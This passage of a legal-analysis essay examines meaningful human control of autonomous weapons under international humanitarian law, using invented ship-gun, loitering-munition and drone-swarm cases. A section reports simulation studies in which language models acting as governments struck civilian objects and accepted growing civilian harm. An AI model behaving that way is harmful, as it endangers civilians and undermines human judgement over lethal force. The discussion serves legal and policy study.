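Critics object that "meaningful" could mean almost anything. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), concede that the requirement was then "little more than an empty box". Roff and Moyes see the openness as deliberate, since the word only marks the need for states to work out what kind of control is necessary. In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), the campaign Stop Killer Robots preferred "control" because the term is already widely used in international law and is stronger and broader than "judgment" or "intervention". It included "meaningful" to exclude control that is only nominal.

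IHL relies on other vague words, including "feasible" and "excessive", which commanders apply to particular facts. States have agreed on a definition of "feasible" but not of "meaningful human control". In November 2026 the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve such control. However, the ICRC's legal analysis requires the decisive judgement to be made at activation, while Human Rights Watch wants control at the time of attack, so the two positions can lead to different conclusions about the same launch.

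Vagueness is therefore a serious objection to the claim that the phrase states existing law, because a commander could not know what it required. It is a much weaker objection to a treaty, whose drafters could list the levels, uses and exceptions. Amoroso and Tamburrini's model shows that such a list can be written, whether or not states would accept theirs.

### Defensive weapons already in service

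Another objection is that the test would outlaw guns and interceptors that protect ships and towns. This objection holds against Sharkey's levels if one applies them literally, because the American Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS can engage incoming projectiles by themselves, and an operator may have very little time to stop them.

Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid this result by allowing level 4 for such weapons. They admit that the response to a sudden attack may have to be faster than any person can follow, and suggest displays that use colour to show how closely each incoming object resembles a known projectile. Such displays might help an operator notice an aircraft among the missiles, but they would not give the operator time to deliberate about each shot.

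The exception is still reasonable, mainly because the weapon fires only in defence and its targets are shells and rockets, which carry nobody and are plainly military. The operator's control over individual shots does little to justify it. Supporters of the view therefore have to accept that a narrow choice of targets can make up for weak control during the attack, and they need a reason not to accept the same for an unoccupied military radar in an empty desert. Amoroso and Tamburrini's reason is that loitering makes a weapon less predictable, but this is much less true of a short search than of a long one over a changing area.

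### How the three cases fare

Case A, the ship's gun, fails Sharkey's test because its operator has only moments to veto each shot. It passes under Amoroso and Tamburrini's model if states agree to the exception for defensive weapons. Roff and Moyes would probably allow it if the ten minutes count as a single attack and the captain's information about nearby aircraft is current. If the console failed, the gun would drop to level 5. The captain would then have to switch it off, unless ten minutes of fire within the gun's short range is limited enough that every shot can be traced to the captain's decision.

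Case B is unacceptable to ICRAC and falls outside Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions, even over empty desert, because the munition loiters, chooses its own target and has no link to a person for two hours. Roff and Moyes are slightly less restrictive. The munition has one warhead, so it cannot go on to a second attack, and the user's information might stay current if the area were much smaller and the search lasted only a few minutes. The other three views all allow a launch over desert known to be empty. A treaty could prohibit such a launch, but present law does not appear to.

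Case C does not satisfy any version of this view, because the supervisor has only a short veto, the drones work as a swarm, and the mission is not defensive. The commander could comply with Amoroso and Tamburrini's default by having the drones report possible targets and wait for a person to choose among them. If the software found 28 lorries in forty minutes, as in the earlier example, one person might still fall behind, and the drones would then miss some military lorries. Under a veto, the same delay could let the drones attack a civilian lorry and kill the people in it.

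## Whether a human must make the legal judgement

The ICRC and supporters of meaningful human control both think IHL already requires a person to judge an attack, though they disagree about when. Additional Protocol I does not state this requirement, so they infer it from the wording of the rules.

The wording could support the modest claim that only people, and the states and armed groups they act for, have duties under IHL. The UN expert group accepted this in 2019, and hardly anyone disputes it. The wording could also support the more ambitious claim that only people may carry out the assessments those duties involve. This second claim does not follow from the first, because people often use machines to meet their legal duties. For example, a ship's captain has a duty to avoid collisions and may rely on radar to find other ships.

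### What the treaty's wording proves

Article 57(2)(a) addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) reports that experts at a SIPRI workshop in Stockholm in November 2022 cited this phrase more than any other. The phrase specifies who must verify a target, but not how they must do it. Commanders have long relied on scouts, photographs and radar, and nobody thinks they must look at every target themselves.

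The drafting history does not support the ambitious claim either. According to Eric Talbot Jensen's *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Switzerland complained at the negotiating conference that the phrase might burden junior soldiers with decisions that belonged to senior officers. Several delegations agreed, but most wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat in which a junior officer has to decide. The delegates were debating rank, not choosing between people and machines, so their debate does not show whether they meant to exclude or allow machines.

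The proportionality rule compares the civilian harm that "may be expected" with the military advantage "anticipated". These words require a forecast before the attack but do not specify who makes it. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* applies the standard of the reasonable military commander. Since the rules leave the assessment to such a commander's discretion, the law requires a human assessment somewhere in the decision cycle, and the open question is where. The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen quotes, replies that the standard is a product of history and that lawyers could adapt it to computers. He may be right, but by proposing to adapt the standard, he seems to concede that it now refers to a human commander.

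The same article offers a better textual argument. It requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "refrain from deciding to launch" it if they should expect it to be disproportionate. This ties the assessment to a decision that a person takes. An officer who launches an attack without considering the civilian harm has not complied with the article, even if nobody is hurt. The argument supports requiring a human judgement about whether to launch the attack, but it does not show that a person must make every calculation behind that judgement. Whether a person must also judge each strike depends on what counts as an attack.

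The presumption of civilian status applies "in case of doubt", and doubt is normally a state of mind. Software can imitate it by reporting a probability and holding fire below some threshold, which somebody has to choose because the Protocol gives no percentage. Most of the experts in Stockholm, and perhaps all, accepted that programmers could encode doubt in this way. They thought such code should only be a fail-safe alongside a person's evaluation, not a replacement for it.

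A high probability may also rest on poor grounds. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a soldier who concludes that someone is a civilian after seeing Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, helping them. The conclusion may be true, but the soldier has no good reason for it, because the charity treats fighters too. Software that learned to rely on such a clue would have the same problem, and a person could not detect it from the probability alone. This is a reason for a person to understand how the software reaches its results, but it does not prove that only a human can apply the presumption.

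### The reply that the law prescribes an analysis

Jensen argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis, no matter who or what performs it. He thinks the standard should be the "best application possible", even if a machine achieves it. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that enhancing human control is not itself an aim of the treaties. Ney saw control as a useful means of respecting distinction, proportionality and precautions.

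This is a good answer to the ambitious claim, but it permits less than it might seem to. Jensen goes through Article 57 clause by clause and finds no insurmountable legal obstacle, but he accepts that technology at the time could not match human judgement. He thinks that choosing the least dangerous of several targets inherently requires judgement, so a weapon that made the choice would have to be able to make it correctly. His argument therefore leaves room only for a future weapon that can do the analysis. He relies on weapons reviews to establish whether a weapon can do so, which is hard to determine before any particular attack.

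In his companion article on the "erroneous" requirement of human judgement, Jensen argues that the law does not currently require a human decision to select and engage targets, because states have reached no consensus on the legal role of human decisions. This inference works for customary law, which needs a general practice that states accept as law. It is weaker for a treaty already in force, because disagreement among states about what Article 57 means does not show that the less demanding reading is correct.

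Accountability is another common argument for human judgement. One participant in Stockholm said that "the law does not bite on machines". Jensen answers that Article 57 applies to commanders at every level, and that the people who develop, review and approve a weapon are also responsible. Military inquiries and administrative sanctions could deal with cases where prosecutors could not prove intent. These points help establish who is responsible for an attack, but not what that person must have considered before launching it. If a dozen people share responsibility, it is possible that none of them considered the civilians.

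### What people may delegate

Bruun and colleagues found broad agreement that IHL lets people use autonomous functions to inform, support and partly implement their legal evaluations, but only within limits. Besides wording and accountability, participants' reasons for these limits included judgements that technical indicators cannot capture. They also mentioned the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that preserves the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Kurosaki argues instead that the clause favours autonomous weapons if they spare more civilians.

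The United States and Britain would allow heavy reliance on machines, as long as decisions reflect human agency and people remain accountable. The workshop's participants also disagreed about whether the limits come from the law or from current technology. The distinction matters because better software could remove a technical limit but not a legal one. The workshop had only 27 experts, who spoke anonymously, so it is better evidence of the range of legal opinion than of what states accept as law.

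Whether a human must make the legal judgement seems to depend on the task. In case B, detecting a radar signal is a technical task, deciding whether its source is a military objective is one of classification, and deciding whether the expected harm to people nearby would be excessive is one of evaluation.

The case for delegation is very strong for technical tasks such as sensing radar emissions, which nobody can do without a machine. The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out such tasks, but wants a person to assess whether the machines do them well enough for the attack to be lawful.

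The argument against this is that apparently technical work can involve interpretation. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) considers agents that use large language models to combine data from many sensors. Such an agent might decide that a radar reading of 45 miles per hour and a camera reading of 38 belong to the same vehicle. It might also decide which sensor to consult next and when it has enough evidence. A commander who then approves a strike bases that judgement on data the agent has already interpreted. Davidovic concludes that some of these agents are incompatible with human judgement in lethal operations, even when a person takes the final decision.

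It is unclear how widely armed forces use agents for this, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for them "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Human intelligence officers also select and interpret what a commander sees, so relying on someone else's interpretation cannot by itself mean that the commander has not made the judgement. The concern is more serious if the commander has no practical way to find out what the agent discarded, or why. It is much less serious with a radar receiver that reports a frequency and a bearing.

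A machine can match an object to a description that a person has already assessed. For example, a person decides that every radar of a certain type in the area is a military objective, and the munition finds one. This division of work seems consistent with the treaty for objects that are military by nature. But according to Bruun and colleagues, lawyers disagree about the "specific military objective" at which an attack must be directed. Some think it can be a class of targets, while others think that for autonomous weapons it must be one particular target.

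Recognising an object does not settle its legal status, because whether destroying it offers a definite military advantage is partly a value judgement. The ICRC therefore treats deciding that something is a military objective as a legal judgement for people to make. It also rejects broad classification in advance, except to some extent for objects that are military by nature. This objection is persuasive for lorries, whose status depends on their use. With a radar, however, a person makes most of the legal judgement in advance, and the machine's remaining task is close to a technical one.

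Software might evaluate harm faster than a person, and with newer information. Devitt imagines a projectile that aborts when a child walks into the target building, or compares the harm from hitting different corners of the building. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that AI is likely to make some indeterminate parts of targeting law more objective.

Estimates of blast damage could certainly become more objective. The weighing is harder to make objective because users would have to put numbers on their values, as participants in Stockholm noted, and better sensors cannot show which numbers are right. Suppose one strike would probably kill one civilian, while another would injure six and destroy a village's only well. If the program counts a death as 1, an injury as 0.1 and the well as 0.3, the second strike scores 0.9 and looks less harmful than the first.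 If an injury counts as 0.2, the second strike scores 1.5 and looks worse.

Commanders face the same choice, usually without writing down any numbers. If a commander chooses the weights for an operation and understands their effect, a person has made the value judgement and the software applies it. If a contractor chose them years earlier and the commander has never seen them, no one responsible for the attack has judged whether the harm is excessive. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes, adds that the law may be deliberately vague, since vague terms leave room for context and for people to contest a commander's decision afterwards. Software needs precise labels to learn from, and the law may not supply them.

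Software that can only stop a strike raises fewer legal problems than software that can authorise one. If a commander has judged an attack lawful and the munition aborts because it detects a child, the software has added a precaution, and there is little legal reason to object. If the software instead assesses the child's death as proportionate and goes ahead, it has replaced the commander's judgement. That is hard to reconcile with a duty on people to refrain from launching excessive attacks, unless the commander had already considered that kind of harm.

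### What tests of language models add

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, including some with human shields, cultural sites and military objectives beside protected buildings. The most advanced proprietary models maintained "functional compliance" with the law, and having models set out their reasoning first helped to prevent inadvertent violations. Models small enough for battlefield hardware had violation rates approaching 70 per cent. The small models' results are more relevant to a weapon with no data link, because it has to carry its own computer.

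*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three older models acting as governments in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian objects. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on.

Newer models may well do better, and violation rates are hard to interpret without a comparison with military officers on the same scenarios. These tests also gave the models written accounts of the situation, so they provide little evidence about how well models recognise targets from sensor data. The results are good evidence against handing legal evaluation to an off-the-shelf model of that period, but they cannot show that the law forbids handing it to a better one.

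### Surrender and wounds

Surrender is a hard test for the claim that a machine may classify targets by following a person's instructions. A soldier's status can change after a person activates the weapon, and the change may depend on what the soldier means by a gesture.

Article 41 of the Protocol protects a person "who is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture or incapacity. The protection lasts only while the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The words "should be recognized" set a standard for the attacker without naming a human observer, which helps Jensen's position. They also make it harder to excuse a weapon that fails to recognise such a person. An artillery crew several miles away may be unable to see a soldier raise both hands, but if a drone with a working camera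 is hovering twenty metres from that soldier, it is difficult to deny that someone should have recognised the surrender.

There is a reasonable case for letting machines try to make these judgements. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes recognising protected symbols, basic signs of surrender and perhaps people who are *hors de combat* as ranging from easy to difficult, "but not impossible". It shows standard software picking out the markings on a military hospital's tents and trucks. It also mentions surrender beacons, which would let a machine detect an agreed signal instead of interpreting an ambiguous gesture. And a drone can wait for a second look when a soldier might not reasonably take the risk.

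But a wounded soldier is harder to recognise than a red cross, which has a standard shape. The ICRC points out that wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical help. To a sensor, that movement could look like an advance. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) raises the opposite problem, that an autonomous weapon would have to distinguish soldiers lying in ambush from people who need protection. A beacon would not help someone who was unconscious or had lost it.

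A user could instruct the weapon to spare anyone who is lying down, has raised both hands or is approaching without a visible weapon. This would protect many wounded and surrendering soldiers, but also many who were still fighting. A narrower instruction would make the weapon more useful militarily but would fail to spare some of the people the law protects. Military advantage cannot justify deliberately attacking these people, so the user cannot treat such mistakes as incidental harm to be weighed under the proportionality rule.

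For now, this is a strong case for having a person check the target before a weapon strikes a human being. But it depends on what machines can recognise, and the wording of Article 41 would not obviously exclude software that recognised surrender and wounds as well as a competent soldier does. People who want a permanent legal bar on attacking people without a human check therefore need an ethical argument or a new treaty.

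Paul Scharre's memory of an Afghan girl, which Devitt retells, illustrates the ethical argument. The girl circled Scharre's sniper team with her goats while reporting its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her, although a weapon programmed to follow the law might have treated her as a lawful target. Many people would want a human to make that decision, but the law may not have required the soldiers to hold their fire, so their restraint is weak evidence that it requires a human judge.

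### Judging an attack and being able to stop it

A duty to judge an attack differs from a duty to intervene in it. Someone who fires an artillery shell at a carefully checked target has judged the attack but cannot stop it after firing. Michael Horowitz and Scharre, whom Jensen quotes, observe that people have never been able to call off a projectile, even a thrown rock. Devitt gives the example of an arrow with stabilisers that correct its flight. The archer cannot control the arrow after releasing it, but it still does what the archer intended.

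A person may also be able to stop an attack without having judged whether it is lawful. The military researcher Merel Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot who cannot see the target because of bad weather and relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. The pilot does not gather intelligence or carry out a legal analysis, but could still decline to release the bomb. Jensen uses this example to show that control in modern warfare is distributed among many people. It also shows that the person who releases a weapon need not be the one who judges the attack. However, a targeting team that included a lawyer had already reviewed this target, so the example is not a precedent for an attack that nobody has judged.

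The table applies the distinction to the invented cases.

| | Someone can stop the strike | Nobody can stop the strike |
|---|---|---|
| **A person has judged the attack** | Case A, if the captain has checked for aircraft and the operator can hold fire | Case B, over desert that the user has checked |
| **Nobody has adequately judged the attack** | Case C, if the commander knows little about the traffic and the supervisor cannot tell the lorries apart | Case B, over villages that the user knows nothing about |

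The duty to judge comes mainly from the rules on planning and launching attacks, and it applies even to a weapon that nobody can recall. The duty to intervene comes mainly from the rule on cancelling or suspending an attack. It arises when a problem becomes apparent and requires only what is feasible.

Jensen is stricter about cancellation than about human judgement. He says every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using either outside information or evidence from its own sensors. The munition in case B would then need some way to detect people beside the radar, and the radar's signal cannot reveal them. But he accepts that some attacks, such as those with missiles, cannot be cancelled after launch. Case B might fall within that exception, although its munition searches for two hours, unlike an ordinary missile.

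A veto does not make up for a missing judgement. In case C, the commander does not know about the traffic, and the supervisor cannot correct this because the screen does not show who is in the lorries. A sound judgement before launch also does not end the duty to cancel the attack while someone can still do so. The ICRC makes this point when it says that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own.

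## What counts as one attack and when it begins

A duty to judge every attack could require one judgement for a whole operation or a new one before each shot, depending on what counts as one attack. The definition in Article 49 of Additional Protocol I does not specify when an attack begins or ends, or how many strikes it can contain.

The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024), a summary of work by its researcher Jonathan Kwik, gives an example. At noon a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the commander sends it against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. The commander has launched thirteen attacks if each shot counts, eight if each target counts and two if each activation counts. Kwik's method, based on closeness in time and place, gives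 five, presumably because the platoon's tanks were together and count as one attack, while the four tanks in the city were on separate roads and count as one each.

When an attack begins matters as much as how many attacks there are, because it affects who must judge the attack and on what information. The main interpretations of the law cover both questions.

| Reading | What counts as one attack | When it begins | What a person must judge |
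|---|---|---|---|
| Whole operation | Everything the weapon does after one activation | At activation | The operation as a whole, once |
| Strike from selection | Each engagement of a target | When the weapon selects the target | Disputed, because no person acts at that moment |
| Strike from activation (the ICRC's view) | Each engagement of a target | At activation | Every strike that could foreseeably follow |

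### The whole operation as one attack

Activation is the last thing a person has to do, so it is natural to treat everything that follows as one attack. People already call an artillery barrage a single attack, even if it involves hundreds of shells. The 2019 American working paper, which Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac quote, also says that a single firing might be only one part of an attack.

This reading requires only one human judgement, however long the weapon operates. A munition that searched a province for two days would need no more judgements than one that searched a valley for ten minutes. Kwik's *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* rejects this reading as too broad because it permits extensive autonomous activity.

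Article 51 of the Protocol limits this reading. It forbids bombarding a town as if several clearly separate military objectives in it were one. A commander therefore cannot treat a town containing six radars as one large target. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac leave open whether the rule also prevents a user from programming a weapon to strike several separate targets in one mission. The rule concerns the target, so it does not settle how long an attack may last.

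An attack that lasts two hours is still in progress after ninety minutes, so the duty to cancel or suspend it continues. Anyone with a working link to the weapon may therefore have to act on new information.

### Each strike as an attack that begins at selection

Nothing violent happens while a weapon is only searching. A patrol that leaves camp to look for the enemy has not yet attacked anyone, and a circling munition is in a similar position. In case A, if the crew switches the ship's gun to automatic mode and no missile arrives, it is odd to say that the crew has attacked. The American paper likewise says that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack.

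Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac suggest that an attack begins when a person or object becomes directly endangered. This test could lead to the same conclusion, but they show that the danger might become direct when the weapon selects a target, when it first identifies something as a possible target, or when it is activated, since everyone in the area is potentially in danger from then on. Under the same test, the attack ends when the danger does, for example because the weapon has run out of munitions or stopped searching.

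No autonomous weapon can comply if an attack begins at target selection and a person must judge it at that moment. Kwik therefore finds that counting each shot as an attack would rule out autonomous weapons entirely, and considers that interpretation too narrow to fit the principles and practice of targeting.

If no person has to judge the attack at that moment, the danger is that software makes the only check. But the commander would still have duties, because Article 57 also binds those who plan an attack, and someone who releases a munition to hunt for radars has planned the strikes that follow. The duty of constant care also covers the search. In practice, this reading also leads to a judgement before activation.

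### Each strike as an attack that begins at activation

According to the ICRC, an autonomous weapon carries out one attack each time it selects and engages a particular person or object, even if it fires several times at once. The ICRC holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because a person must judge each strike and can do so only before activation.

This argument is partly circular. It places the start of the attack at the last point when a person can judge it, which assumes that a person must judge each strike. Someone who thinks software may make that judgment has little reason to accept that starting point.

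The reading also has some odd consequences. The number of attacks can't be known until the weapon has finished. If it strikes five targets over an hour, it has carried out five attacks that all began at the same moment. If it finds no targets, there was no attack, although its user had to assess the attacks it might carry out.

A saboteur who sets a bomb under a bridge to explode at six the next morning arguably begins the attack when setting the bomb, and has to consider then who will be on the bridge at six. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe autonomous weapons as time-delay weapons for a similar reason. But unlike the saboteur, who knows where and when the bomb will explode, the user of an autonomous weapon has to consider many places and times.

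### The comparison with mines

States dealt with a similar delay when they wrote rules for landmines. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), repeats part of Additional Protocol I's ban on indiscriminate attacks, but it refers to indiscriminate "use" instead of "attacks". It defines this use as certain kinds of "placement", including placing a mine where the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The treaty also requires advance warning, where circumstances permit, of mine-laying that may affect civilians.

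The person laying a mine therefore has to assess the harm it may cause when a vehicle drives over it days or weeks later. The ICRC cites these rules to support its view that an attack begins at activation. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac likewise think activating an autonomous weapon is probably the closest equivalent to placing a mine.

The comparison is helpful but inconclusive. The drafters may have chosen "use" over "attacks" because they thought the two were equivalent, or because they did not consider laying a mine to be an attack and so needed a separate rule. The treaty covers mines on land, including on beaches and at river crossings, but excludes anti-ship mines at sea, so it gives only indirect guidance about a munition searching over water.

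A mine also stays where someone put it, so its user has only one place to assess. The treaty still adds duties, such as fencing and monitoring minefields, and limits how long some mines remain active. The states that tied the legal judgement to placement evidently did not think this judgement was always enough.

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac mention a possible exception for weapons that people activate outside the search area. If a munition flies for forty minutes before it starts searching, the attack might begin only when it arrives. The later start would matter if the munition had a data link, because someone could check the area again before the search. Without a link, the user's last chance to judge the attack is still at launch.

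### Military advantage and the attack "as a whole"

States also disagree about the unit for judging proportionality. The ICRC lists ten states, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, that have said military advantage must be judged for an attack "as a whole", not only for isolated parts of it. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual takes a similar position.

Suppose an enemy air-defence network has twelve radars with overlapping coverage. Destroying one may achieve almost nothing, because the others cover the gap, but destroying all twelve would let aircraft through. If a commander had to judge each strike on its own, each might seem pointless, even though together they would be very valuable.

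Expected harm and military advantage have to be measured over the same strikes. If each of the twelve strikes is expected to kill 0.5 civilians, the whole attack is expected to kill six. A commander who, for each strike, weighed 0.5 deaths against the value of destroying the entire network would count that value twelve times. The commander should compare either the total harm with the total advantage or each strike's harm with that strike's contribution to the result.

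These methods can lead to different decisions. Suppose that eleven of the radars are in empty country and the twelfth is beside a block of flats, where a strike would kill six people. Six deaths might be acceptable when weighed against the advantage of destroying the whole network. But if the twelfth radar contributes little to the network, the strike on it could be excessive when assessed separately.

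According to the ICRC, a commander may consider the advantage of the wider attack if the strikes are related, as strikes on a single air-defence system would be. The wider attack can include strikes by ordinary weapons, but it must be "a finite event with defined limits". If the strikes are unrelated, the commander must assess the advantage of each one separately.

The proportionality rule counts only "concrete and direct" military advantage. The ICRC takes that phrase to mean advantage that is substantial and relatively close, which excludes anything speculative. Without those conditions, a whole campaign could count as one attack, and a commander could justify almost any civilian death by the value of winning the war.

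Activating a weapon once does not by itself make all its strikes part of one attack. If a munition carrier destroys a radar and, an hour later, an unrelated tank, the two strikes do not necessarily contribute to one result. Two weapons activated by different people can still be part of the same attack. The declarations about the attack "as a whole" give limited support to the whole-operation reading because they concern military advantage. They do not specify when an attack begins or relax the requirement that each target be lawful.

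### A civilian ship arrives after fifty minutes

Suppose the 400 square kilometres in case B cover a group of islands and the sea around them, and the enemy has mobile air-defence radars on the islands. Fifty minutes after the user releases the munition, a civilian research vessel enters the area. Its weather radar matches the target profile. Two minutes later, the munition selects the vessel and dives on it. The munition has no data link, so nobody on the attacking side knows the vessel is there.

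If the whole operation is one attack, the user had to judge it once, at release. The user had to decide whether the munition could distinguish enemy radars from other signals well enough in this area, whether any further precautions were feasible and whether the expected harm was proportionate. These judgments had to account for the chance that a civilian ship would arrive, though a very small chance might not have made the launch unlawful. The attack was still in progress at fifty minutes, but nobody could stop it.

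If the attack began when the munition selected its target, it began at fifty-two minutes, and no person made a judgement then. If the law requires a human judgement at the start of every attack, the strike was unlawful, and so would have been a strike on a real enemy radar at the same moment. If it does not, the user's responsibility comes from planning the attack, and the user had to consider at release what the munition might find later.

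On the ICRC's reading, the attack on the vessel began when the user released the weapon, while the vessel was still outside the area. At that point, the user had to be satisfied that any foreseeable strike during the next two hours would be lawful. If ships with similar radars regularly used these waters, the user should have changed the search area or the target profile, or not launched at all. If there was no reason to expect such a ship and the user had taken all feasible precautions, the strike was a mistake but not necessarily a violation.

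All three readings therefore make the user's decision at release important, although they differ on what it must cover. Whichever reading applies, a person could respond when the ship arrives only with a data link or a different weapon.

### How far one decision can stretch

A longer search is also harder to judge in advance, because ships have more time to enter the search area. At 12 knots, the ship travels about 18.5 kilometres in fifty minutes. To know at release that no ship will enter during the search, the user has to know about the search area and all the waters from which a ship could reach it in that time.

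Suppose the search area is a square with 20-kilometre sides, surrounded by open sea. If a ship can travel *d* kilometres during the search, the total area to check is 400 + 80*d* + π*d*² square kilometres. The table gives the results for ships travelling at up to 12 knots.

| Length of search | Distance a ship can travel | Total area to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.7 km | About 740 square km |
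| 30 minutes | 11 km | About 1,700 square km |
| 2 hours | 44 km | About 10,100 square km |
| 9 hours | 200 km | About 142,000 square km |

Nine hours is realistic. A source quoted in Jensen's *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* gives it as the maximum flight time of the Harpy NG, a newer version of Israel's radar-hunting munition. The area corresponding to that flight time is larger than Greece.

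A user does not have to find every boat in that area. Shipping routes, traffic records or a more precise target profile could rule out most of the danger. But as the search gets longer, the user relies less on observation and more on predictions about where ships will go. The decision can still be sound if those predictions are good, as they might be for a closed military zone, but it is much weaker where traffic is irregular.

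The campaign group Article 36 (2015) told government experts that an attack can include several uses of force but must have limits in time and space. It proposed limits tight enough for a commander to obtain and assess the information needed for an informed judgement.

This is a better guide than a fixed number of hours because it connects the length of the attack to what the commander can know. States have also spoken in general terms. According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, the chair of the UN expert group noted in 2020 that human judgement had to be reasonably close in time to an attack to remain valid. They add that the assessment needs to be made closer to the time force is used where conditions change quickly or civilians are likely to be present.

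The number of strikes raises the same problem. In case C, if six drones strike lorries in one convoy within a minute, the same information about the convoy may be enough to judge all six strikes. If another drone strikes a single lorry across town half an hour later, that information is of little use in judging the strike. Under Kwik's method, this would probably be a separate attack, and the commander would have to verify the target again. The ICRC would also count each lorry as a separate attack, but would require the commander to judge every possible strike before activating the drones.

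One practical test is whether the commander could have explained at activation why each foreseeable kind of strike would be lawful in each part of the area. A commander who knows that every radar of a certain type on an empty island belongs to the enemy could do this without knowing which radar the munition will hit. A commander who knows only that some military lorries are near a town could not. That commander has decided to start a search, but does not yet know enough to decide on the attacks that may result.

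Changes during the operation can also require a new decision. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac suggest that a user who alters the target profile may have begun a new attack, which would presumably require a new legal assessment. Resuming a suspended attack might not count as beginning a new one. But suppose the supervisor in case C pauses the drones for twenty minutes while refugees pass and then lets them continue. The traffic may have changed completely during the pause, so the duty of constant care should require a fresh assessment even if lawyers call it the same attack.

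## Whether a supervisor with a power to stop is enough in law

The supervisor in case C who pauses the drones to let refugees pass is carrying out the duty in Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is protected or the civilian harm would be excessive. This clause is the main legal basis for the idea that someone should be able to stop an autonomous weapon. But it does not specify who must stop the attack or to whom the problem must become apparent.

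### Who has to stop the attack

Even if the duty falls mainly on those who plan or decide upon an attack, a junior operator who planned nothing may be the first to notice a problem. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* quotes the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert group's restatement of the law on cyber operations, on this point. The experts think that people who only carry out an attack must also take appropriate steps if they learn that the target may be protected. An operator who doesn't know what the target is has a narrower duty to verify it, limited to what is feasible from that position.

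The ICRC places the duty on the parties to the conflict, who must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack. This wording is softer than the Protocol's "shall", but it makes the duty harder to avoid by dividing up the work. Suppose one sailor can see the radar picture and only an officer in another compartment may stop the gun. The navy has both the knowledge and the power to act, so it can hardly excuse itself by arguing that no single person had both.

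### Does anyone have to keep watch?

On a narrow reading, the duty to cancel an attack binds only someone who is watching and able to act. Nothing "becomes apparent" to a user who has no contact with the weapon, so the duty never arises for that user. Britain's statement about "practical possibility", which Ford cites, supports this reading. Jensen likewise says the duty continues until the attack is launched, because nobody can recall a shell once it is fired. Germany told the UN expert group in 2020 that precautions do not "necessarily" require human intervention. According to Bruun and colleagues, the German position covers users who have "sufficient assurance" that the weapon will behave predictably and lawfully once they activate it.

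Several other states think the same clause does require real-time human involvement while force is being used. Bruun and colleagues find some support for this view in a 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which says that attackers using long-range weapons often have no direct view of the target, and so "even greater caution is required". This is only weak support, because an attacker can be cautious by studying the target beforehand.

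The wording of the clause on cancelling attacks favours the narrow reading. Article 41 protects a soldier who "should be recognized" as surrendering or wounded, so the drafters knew how to cover what an attacker ought to have noticed, but they did not do so in this clause. If the clause stood alone, an army could switch off a working camera and say that nothing had become apparent.

The duty of constant care closes most of this gap, because it applies "in the conduct of military operations" and not only to attacks. The 1987 commentary defines such operations as movements, manoeuvres and other activities that armed forces carry out "with a view to combat". That definition covers a munition searching for radars even if lawyers think its attack has not yet begun. The Tallinn experts concluded that the people involved may never ignore the effects of their operations on civilians, and that they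 need to stay aware of the situation throughout, not only during preparation. Their manual concerns cyber operations and is not binding, but they derived this conclusion from the word "constant", which applies to every kind of weapon.

The duty to verify targets supports the same conclusion. Lawyers who reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal's prosecutor thought a commander must set up an effective system for gathering information about targets, and must direct forces to use the technical means they have to identify targets during operations. An officer who turned off the camera would therefore breach these duties, whatever the clause on cancelling attacks requires.

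There is a duty to keep watch where feasible, which comes mainly from the duties to take constant care and verify targets. How closely someone must watch depends on what could change. Over an empty sea, checking the air traffic every few minutes may be enough, whereas a road near a town could need continuous monitoring.

The ICRC reaches a similar result by considering when attackers must gather information. They must collect and analyse it up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Because the duty to cancel continues during the attack, instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions on their own. This argument is persuasive when someone can receive new information and act on it. If nobody can, the continuing duty has no effect, and the dispute is then about whether the attacker should have used that weapon at all.

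It is also unclear whether a person must stop the attack. Germany argued that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself, and the clause's impersonal wording allows this. The ICRC replies that a self-deactivation mechanism or a sensor-based fuse does not in itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. Both can be right, because an automatic abort when a munition detects a crowd is a useful precaution, but the munition will respond only to dangers that its designers anticipated. The automatic abort therefore does not justify leaving the screen unattended if an operator could watch for other dangers.

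### When the choice of weapon creates a duty

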